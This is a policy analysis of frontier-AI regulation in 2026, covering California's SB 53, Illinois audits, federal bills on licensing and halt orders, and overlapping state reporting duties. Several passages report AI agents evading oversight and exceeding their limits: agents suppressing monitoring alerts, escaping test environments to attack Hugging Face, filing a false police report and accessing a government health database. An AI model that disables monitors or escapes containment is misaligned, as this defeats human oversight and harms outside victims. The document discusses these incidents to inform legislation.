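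Another disclosure looks closer to what SB 53 does cover. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). SB 53 can require a report when a model deceives its developer's monitors, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

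Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or anyone else filed such a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries of these reports. Until the first summary, nobody outside government can say how many incidents developers have reported in the law's first year.

On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these cases. Bonta also accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies and of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this account. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other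 incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company says it has published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also says every major laboratory has found the same problem.

Bonta brought the case under California's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws let a court order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, and neither remedy appears in SB 53's penalty clause. Their fines are smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court could count violations differently. No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public yet.

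Private groups cannot seek SB 53's penalties, so they have turned to the same older law, California's Unfair Competition Law. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The examples in the complaint include a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. If the older law can already cover such conduct, SB 53's main contribution has to be getting information out earlier, and it did not require any in the Hugging Face case.

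The EU's AI Office gained the power to fine developers only four months ago, so it is too early to judge how it will use that power. The EU code would have treated some of these events more strictly, since it requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt.

### Promises that developers write themselves

Critics of SB 53 object that it holds developers only to promises they wrote themselves, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. Supporters reply that a published promise is more useful than a private one, because the state can punish a company for breaking it and outsiders can compare it with other companies' promises.

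Anthropic made a proposal based on this second view in July 2025, while California was still debating the bill. The proposal would cover developers with revenue of around $100 million or spending of around $1 billion a year on research or equipment. They would have to publish a framework and a system card, and lying about following the framework would be illegal. Anthropic opposed detailed government standards because methods of testing models can go out of date within months. It also already had a well-developed framework, so it had little to lose from a law that made its rivals write one.

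The claim about enforcement is correct but incomplete. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework risked mainly its reputation. The state can now seek a penalty for the same conduct, and for lying about it. But enforcement also gives developers a reason to make vague commitments. Suppose one company promises to review its agents' activity logs every day, and another promises "appropriate monitoring". If both go a week without checking, only the first has clearly broken its promise. Lawyers at the first company will notice this, and the next version of its framework may be less precise. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex shows how ambiguous wording can help a developer answer an accusation.

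Readers can compare what developers write in their frameworks more easily than how safe the developers are. Every framework must cover the same ten topics, so anyone can look up how each developer says it protects its models from theft. But readers can't tell whether a 30% limit on one company's test is stricter than a 15% limit on another's unless both companies use the same test.

Other supporters defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Because developers know most about the risks, the law lets them design their own methods and lets the government check their claims. Several contributors and advisers to *Trust but Verify* have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives reports under SB 53. The paper accepts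 that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The events of 2026 support the theory better than they support the law's current design. The state learned a great deal about how developers lose control of their models, but mainly from a victim, the press, OpenAI's disclosures and an investigation under other laws. Requiring developers to report any case where a model escapes a test environment and reaches someone else's computers would cover the Hugging Face attack and add very little burden for a careful developer. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

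Newsom has moved in the same direction. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September he ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state rather than the companies write baseline standards. They also call for wider incident reporting and verified shutdown plans.

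Minimum standards written by the state would address the complaint that developers write their own promises, especially for basic precautions such as isolating dangerous tests and monitoring them continuously. They would be riskier where experts still disagree, such as on how much help with a weapon is too much. The governor's announcement describes the standards as applying to "all AI developers". Taken literally, that would cover thousands of firms that could never have launched an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Legislators could get most of the benefit by applying the standards only to frontier developers.

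## Audits, licences and the power to block a release

California's SB 53 relies mostly on what developers report about themselves. Legislators who want heavier oversight can require an outside audit, have officials test models before release, make developers get a licence for each release, or let the government order a developer to stop.

### Illinois's outside audit

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Akerman estimates that this covers perhaps a dozen companies. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier AI safety and cannot share a financial interest with the developer. The developer must hand over everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents.

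The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, lists any material deviations and signs a certification. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report and to send copies to the state. A bad report does not stop a release, but it gives the attorney general evidence that the developer has broken its own framework. Breaking the framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that hires no auditor risks the same penalties.

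*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audit tests whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether its models are safe. If a framework requires extra safeguards above a 30% success rate on weapons-related tasks, the auditor should catch a company that measured 33% and released the model without those safeguards. A company that measured 28% would pass, even if the auditor thought the limit was far too lenient.

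Some frameworks are too vague to audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes a line from one, "we may also solicit external expert input", which doesn't require the developer to do anything. The center recommends that Illinois publish guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, and that other states set minimum standards for the frameworks.

Annual audits are also slow. If a developer releases a model in February 2028 and its auditor reports in December, the public may not see the results until January 2029. A yearly audit suits procedures that change little from one model to the next, such as controls on who can copy a model's weights, but is much less useful against a dangerous ability that appears between audits.

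Even so, the Illinois law is stricter than the much broader EU AI Act in one respect, because it requires an outside audit and the AI Act usually does not. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that California, New York and parts of the AI Act generally have developers assess their own risks and disclose the results. A European company that sells high-risk hiring software, for example, will sign its own declaration that the software meets the rules. The EU remains stricter about substance, because a developer there cannot comply just by following a weak framework.

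### Licensed verifiers

The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would add a stronger outside check through independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to judge developers' safety measures. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office describes the July version, which she has since revised.

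That version sets two levels of outside checks for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer needs an annual compliance audit if, over three years, its revenue exceeds $50 million and it spends at least $1 billion on AI development. If its revenue exceeds $5 billion and its spending reaches $10 billion, it must also retain a licensed verifier, which can inspect its unredacted records at any time. A developer that spent $12 billion of investors' money but earned $40 million would not be subject to either check.

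Unlike the auditor in Illinois, the verifier judges whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. The standard is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles proportionality in the economist's sense, but it can let a developer skip cheap precautions. Suppose a model promises $20 billion in benefits and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. The expected loss is $200 million, so the model passes. A $1 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $100 million in expected losses, but the standard, read literally, does not require it. A better standard would also require each additional safeguard that is worth its cost.

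A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who can then order a halt. Developers that break the verification rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

### Government testing

Officials can also test a model themselves instead of reviewing the developer's evidence. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would do this. Its staff might check whether a model can break into a simulated power company or help a novice make a toxin. If testing is voluntary, a developer can refuse it, or release a model that did badly. Compulsory testing needs a standard for passing and a limit on how long officials may take.

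Compulsory testing works only if the agency has enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test before release would have real force only once CAISI could keep up with every frontier model. Suppose developers submit 24 models a year and each takes a team six weeks to test. One team can finish about eight a year, so the agency needs three teams. With only two, it would have a backlog of eight models after one year and 16 after two.

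The Institute for Security and Technology also suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, favours licensed private verifiers because the necessary tests do not exist yet. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes such verifiers, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. But someone has to invent the tests either way, and a market with so few customers may not be very competitive.

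### Licences and orders to halt

Under a licensing law, a developer cannot release a model until the government approves it. If the government can only order a halt, the developer can release the model unless officials act. The choice matters most when officials are slow or unsure. If CAISI lost half its staff, a licensing system would delay harmless models, while a system of halt orders would stop fewer dangerous ones. Licensing also requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough, whereas the government usually has to show that a model is dangerous before ordering a halt.

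The July FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

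If a developer earns $5 billion a year from one model, an order to halt it for 45 days would cost about $616 million in revenue. The maximum civil penalty for ignoring an order is $10 million per violation per day, less than the $13.7 million the model brings in daily, so paying for a single violation might be cheaper than complying. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which would probably deter executives more than the fine.

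An order to halt a model works only if the developer is able to shut it down. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers to build in a "kill switch", reviving an idea from California's SB 1047. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee that handles much technology law, later said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

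### How the federal government changed course in 2026

In March 2026 the White House still wanted only a light national law. The next month Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, and limited who could use it. The restriction was the company's own decision, and a less cautious developer could have released a similar model to everyone. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" that followed among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks.

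On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

The same month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. According to Mills, the United States had never before applied export controls directly to a model's weights. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says the department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems". Export law governs what foreigners may receive and was not written to decide whether a model is safe to release at home. Congress had not yet settled when the government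 should stop a model.

Obernolte and Trahan were meanwhile circulating a discussion draft of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and let it license private verifiers, while keeping the government's own testing programme voluntary. It allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. A 30-day breach could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation under the state laws.

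NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits and data-sharing could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but considered it harmful overall because it would displace so many state laws. Seven weeks after the draft appeared, its sponsors introduced the parts on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong.

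In September the White House moved closer to licensing, without waiting for Congress, by reaching an accord with six AI companies. By mid-October it had not published its framework for frontier models, and outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the framework a "de facto AI model licensing system". Four months after ruling out mandatory licences, the administration was running something close to them, and developers outside the accord had no published rules to consult.

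Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that in October the White House also unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Illinois gave them almost 18 months from the signing of its law to prepare for mandatory audits. A company can hire an auditor in a few weeks, but a useful audit also needs agreed tests and people who understand how the laboratory works.

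### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would displace stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who tests the models and whether a developer needs permission for every release.

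| Proposal | Who tests | What a developer needs before release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No routine approval and no binding federal safety standards | Summary released 19 November |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with federal safety standards | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval of each model | Introduced 3 December |

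Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the three. It has lost some political support. Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version, has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one that would license every release. Hashim and colleagues note that it would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. The bill could at least make that practice more predictable, since a statute can specify which models need approval and what their developers have to show.

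Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline in November and a discussion draft soon after. It is the only bipartisan proposal of the three, because Maloy is a Republican. Jacobs says the aim is that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The main complaint about SB 53 is that it relies on such promises.

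Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them, and the Secretary of Commerce could block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which could help a victim such as Hugging Face.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how many resources the developer puts into building them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of the work, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers go well beyond deciding whether a finished model is safe. Limiting how fast capabilities grow would also require a reliable way to measure them.

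Most of the act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. CAISI would need much of the 18 months to write standards and hire evaluators, but several generations of models could appear before the rules applied.

### The case for controlling a few firms closely

Supporters of heavier control argue that developers have had their chance to regulate themselves. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to US Senate leaders asking for binding, government-written safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They said that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that lawmakers could not tell whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments.

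California's lawsuit against OpenAI supports the complaint about transparency. The state alleges that the company publicly disclosed only some of the cases in which it lost control of its agents. If that is right, an outside auditor with full access to the company's records would probably have found many of the others. The case for compulsory audits is therefore fairly strong.

The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence for licensing releases, because OpenAI had not yet released the models involved. A release licence would have come too late unless it also covered testing and internal use, as the SAFE AI Act's evaluations partly would. Evaluators working inside the company might have noticed the earlier signs of escape that California says OpenAI missed or ignored. Rules for isolating dangerous tests would address the problem more directly.

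Licensing makes most sense for a model like Mythos, whose abilities could help many attackers as soon as it became public. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so a halting order may come too late. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still withdraw it. Legislators could require approval before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model, and rely on halting orders for other releases. None of the three bills appears to be based on that distinction.

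### Delay and scarce auditors

Each heavier tool adds delay, which can harm both developers and users of frontier models. Suppose a new model would lead its rivals by six months. A three-month review would use up half of that lead. If rivals faced equally long reviews, the developer might keep its place in the market, but customers would still have to wait, including security teams that could use the model to find and fix flaws before criminals exploited them. Officials may also be too cautious, because they would be blamed for approving a model that caused a disaster but seldom for delaying a useful one.

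The most immediate difficulty is finding qualified auditors. Akerman reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed the Illinois bill because the state had no infrastructure, standards or qualified evaluators for such audits. The association suggested that Illinois first study whether audits were feasible, as Virginia and Connecticut had decided to do. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that an auditing industry was developing and included large international accounting firms. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thinks the audit duty will create demand for auditors and standards.

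Accounting firms can probably learn to check whether a company followed its written procedures, which is most of what Illinois requires. Judging whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent takes much rarer skills, and the people who have them often work for the developers. The shortage of qualified people is therefore a stronger objection to requiring verifiers to judge safety than to the Illinois audit.

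### Capture and the protection of large developers

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. There are only about a dozen possible clients, so an audit firm that lost one for being strict could lose a large part of its income. Illinois's ban on shared financial interests does not remove this pressure. The July FRONTIER Act addresses it by having the government license verifiers and having the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, report every year on their independence. A regulator that assigned verifiers to companies and paid the verifiers from a fee on developers would remove more of the pressure.

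The July bill would weaken another source of discipline, the threat of lawsuits. According to PolicyRisk's *HR 9925* (2026), licensed verifiers would be largely immune from lawsuits over the harms they assess, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity is hard to reconcile with Freedman's argument for verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", though without some protection, few firms might take on work in which a single mistake could bankrupt them.

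Critics also worry that heavy rules protect the largest companies, and some large companies support such rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois law, and OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's mandatory outside reviews in September, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. However, Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, opposed the Illinois law, so not all big technology companies see an advantage in audits. These rules also do not apply to start-ups, since a developer that has spent $10 billion is no longer one. But a company approaching a threshold might find a licence harder to get than an established rival with years of experience dealing with CAISI.

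Large developers may gain more by helping to write a weak law than by supporting a burdensome one. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

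### Political misuse

A government that can stop a model can also use that power to punish a critic or help a friendly company. The risk is greatest when the rules are unpublished, because a developer then cannot show that officials treated it differently from its rivals. The administration's framework had this weakness in October. Licensing carries more of this risk than halting orders do, because officials can hurt a company simply by delaying a decision on its licence.

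The July FRONTIER Act contains protections against such abuse. The Secretary would have to give reasons, state what the developer must do to have the order lifted, and send every order to Congress. The act would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would apparently have barred the Commerce Department from using export licences against Mythos on those grounds, though officials might still have cited other threats to national security.

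Courts provide a further check, but a 45-day order could expire before a judge ruled on it, and the company could lose customers in the meantime. The Washington Examiner article describes a version of the Obernolte-Trahan plan in which an attorney general would ask a court to block a model that a verifier had found too dangerous. A judge would then hear the evidence before the halt. This guards better against political misuse but is too slow for an escaped model, so a sensible law might require court approval for long halts and let officials order short ones themselves.

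## Overlapping state, federal and European rules

A frontier developer that sells its model across the United States and Europe has to obey several of these laws at once. The combined burden depends on how much of the work for one law also counts toward the others. Suppose a safety framework costs $2 million to write and put into practice, and adapting it to another state's law costs $50,000. If all 50 states passed laws requiring a framework, the developer would pay about $4.5 million if it could adapt the same one for every state, and $100 million if each state required a different one.

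Narrow laws can also add up to broad coverage if each applies to different firms or harms. According to CSIS, a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, does not use the 10^26 threshold and instead covers developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on their models over the previous year. Some state laws deal with companion chatbots or hiring software, so a start-up that no frontier law covers may still be subject to several AI laws. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Only a handful of those laws concern catastrophic risk, so most of the "patchwork" that companies complain about comes from other laws.

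### One incident, five reports

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a large developer learns that one of its agents escaped its control and disrupted a hospital in Lyon, and a patient died as a result. The developer has signed the EU code and offers the model in California, New York and Illinois. All three states require reports even though the death happened in France. New York's act, for example, applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state.

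| Recipient | Deadline | Due |
|---|---|---|
| New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March |
| Illinois: the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March |
| Illinois: the attorney general | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March |
| EU: the European Commission's AI Office | 10 days | Thursday 11 March |
| California: the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |

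If the agent still threatens lives, all three states also require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. One call would probably meet all three states' requirements.

The states ask for nearly the same facts, mainly the date, a short description and the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident. California collects reports through an online portal that Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center also opens to the public. If the first report takes 40 hours of staff time at $150 an hour and each of the other four takes five hours, all five cost $9,000. Even 80 incidents a year would cost $720,000, or 0.14% of revenue for the smallest developer that counts as large. The EU's follow-up reports would add to this cost.

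The shortest deadline for reporting an incident matters more than the number of offices that receive the report. California's longer deadline gives little relief, because the developer still has to investigate quickly enough for New York and Illinois. The engineers who can explain the incident may still be trying to contain it when those reports are due.

Near-identical laws also make mistakes more likely. CSIS's comparison lists the usual deadline in Illinois as 15 days, but the act published by the Illinois General Assembly sets it at 72 hours.

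### Duplication and conflict

Some overlapping rules cost developers more than filing the same report twice. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will each require a large developer to have a current disclosure statement, naming its owners and contacts, to operate a frontier model in the state. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and a missing one can cost $1,000 a day. Both states also divide the cost of running their programmes among the large developers. If a state spent $6 million a year and 12 developers split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000, far more than the cost of reporting an incident.

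A developer that writes one set of documents for every jurisdiction must meet the strictest version of each duty, a combined burden that is heavier than any one of these laws imposes and that no legislature voted for. The act published by the New York State Senate requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while Illinois requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Illinois also requires an outside audit and machine-readable summaries of risk assessments. The EU code covers additional kinds of risk.

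Conflicting rules burden developers much more than duplicate rules, because obeying one law means breaking another. Suppose one state required models to refuse detailed questions about virus genetics and another forbade developers to withhold lawful scientific information. A developer would have to maintain two versions of its model or leave one of the states. Orders to halt a model are easier to reconcile, since a developer can withdraw the model in Europe and keep selling it in America.

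The three state frontier laws contain little conflict of this kind. None prescribes how a model must answer, and the New York and Illinois acts let developers redact published documents where another state or federal law requires it. But the laws could diverge, because New York's office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation.

New York and Illinois have also prepared for a federal law. New York's office may accept a federal incident report instead of a state one if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict, though the developer must send the state a copy. Illinois can let federal rules replace more of its own duties, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits. Neither state accepts a report filed in another state. A shared form and mutual acceptance would remove most of the duplicate reporting without weakening any duty.

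### How the three state laws came to match

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. California had enacted its law by the time Governor Hochul proposed changes to the New York bill, and her opening proposal repeated SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) adds that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused.

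Hochul and the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed to use California's text with some additions. Legislators secured the 72-hour deadline, the new oversight office and higher fines for repeat violations. CSIS reports that they gave up the original bill's whistleblower protections and its requirement to use outside evaluators. California's law does protect whistleblowers, so New York's is weaker on that point.

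Hochul said the RAISE Act created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note for companies affected by the law, instead stresses that the 72-hour deadline creates another state standard. Both descriptions are fair, but the shared definitions matter more, because a developer can meet two deadlines with one investigation but might have to run two sets of tests if the states defined a frontier model differently.

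Illinois then drew on both the New York and California laws. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, called it nearly the same as those two, according to Cities 92.9. Illinois took the definitions the two laws share, New York's deadline and disclosure statement, and California's approach to whistleblowers, and added an audit. It also barred local governments from regulating frontier models, so Chicago cannot add its own rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three states deliberately coordinated their laws.

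### Attempts to replace state law

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law as a "ceiling" that stops states from demanding more than the federal law does, or as a "floor" that sets a minimum and lets them go further. In the first major attempt at preemption, in 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws with no federal safety law to replace them. The moratorium was part of a large budget bill, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote showed little support for such a ban, but it didn't show that 99 senators approved of every state AI law.

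By November, Republicans were circulating new language to block the enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December, President Trump issued an executive order. Because a president cannot repeal state laws by order, it relied on lawsuits and financial pressure. Government Technology reported that states with laws the administration considered onerous risked losing federal broadband funding. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

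The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. In Colorado, the governor's own doubts and xAI's lawsuit also contributed. California, New York and Illinois went ahead with their frontier laws.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national law that would displace existing and future state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft released by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan in June, was narrower. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on marking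 AI-generated content.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal version, but the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. The line between development and use would also have caused disputes. For instance, a state law requiring companion chatbots to be tested for their effects on teenagers before launch could count as regulating either one.

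*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, in return for a federal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. By early December, however, the three leading frontier bills in Congress would all have left stronger state laws in force. Such a federal minimum protects the states' work but does little to reduce duplication. The developer in the Lyon example might have to send a sixth report unless the states accepted the federal one. Illinois might refuse under the SAFE AI Act, which relies on government evaluators rather than independent auditors.

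### What a patchwork costs

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues for a single preemptive law on the grounds that experience with other digital technologies shows a patchwork of laws is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The best-known estimates of what a patchwork costs come from privacy law. In 2022 ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated that 50 state privacy laws could cost businesses outside the states that passed them $98 billion to $112 billion a year, and more than $1 trillion over ten years.

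ITIF's estimate came from a model rather than companies' accounts, and it counted lost productivity as well as direct compliance costs. It also assumed a privacy law in every state, though fewer than half had passed a comprehensive one by 2025. More importantly, a single national law would also cost businesses money, so the cost of the patchwork is only the difference between complying with many laws and complying with one equally strict law. That difference must be smaller than ITIF's total.

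Estimates of compliance costs depend heavily on how many firms a law covers. Consultants working for California's justice department forecast that the state's 2018 privacy law would impose up to $55 billion in initial costs. They multiplied the number of affected businesses by an assumed cost for each, from $50,000 for the smallest to $2 million for the largest.

No comparable estimate seems to exist for frontier laws alone. If differences between the states cost each of a dozen developers $2 million a year, the total would be $24 million, or about one four-thousandth of ITIF's lower figure. The $2 million is a guess, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, the privacy estimates would be a poor guide to the cost of overlapping frontier laws. Those estimates are more relevant to state laws on hiring or chatbots, which can cover thousands of firms.

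### One national rule or many experiments

There are reasons besides cost to favor a national law. Federal officials can use classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, which state emergency officials may never see. A national law also gives every voter a say. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) observes that New York and California are now setting de facto rules for the whole country, including people who cannot vote in either state.

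But a national rule can be too weak, and preemption would then prevent states from adding stronger protections. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the states' minimum protections into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts. These objections are strongest against a long preemption period, since Congress has been slow to legislate and models change within months. A three-year limit reduces the danger, but companies could face a new set of state rules when it expires.

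Supporters of state law often describe the states as laboratories that test policies before Congress adopts them. CSIS partly agrees. The most demanding proposals, such as California's shutdown duty, failed, while more modest ones became law and then shaped the federal drafts. Experience in Illinois will soon show whether developers can find competent auditors and how much the audits cost.

The states are much less useful for learning whether a rule makes models safer. A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so an audit in Illinois also affects the model people use in Ohio, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Closely matched laws are cheaper to obey, but states that copy each other try fewer ideas and repeat the same mistakes. When California officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, they exposed a gap that New York and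 Illinois had already copied into their own laws.

### Why firms may follow the strictest rule everywhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European rules through global markets, which can happen without any foreign legislature acting. A company that sells in the EU has to follow EU rules there, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two versions of its business. The same can happen within a country when a large state such as California sets the stricter rule.

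Frontier models are prone to this effect because they are hard to divide by territory. At the prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. If New York required an extra $1 million of safety tests before release, no developer would train a second model for the other 49 states to avoid testing the first. The test results would also apply wherever the company sold that model, and anyone could read its published framework.

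Other duties do not spread as easily. A developer can report an incident to Illinois without reporting it to states that do not require it. It can also delay a product in one market, as Meta and Apple did in Europe, or turn on a safeguard only for users in certain places. A stricter rule spreads when applying it to everyone costs less than treating users in each place differently, and when the market is too valuable to leave.

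The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, much as global companies chose to apply the GDPR worldwide. The GDPR's record is more mixed. Websites cut their use of outside suppliers even where the law did not bind them, but European news sites were soon tracking visitors from outside Europe more than before. Companies could easily tell where visitors were and treat them differently based on location.

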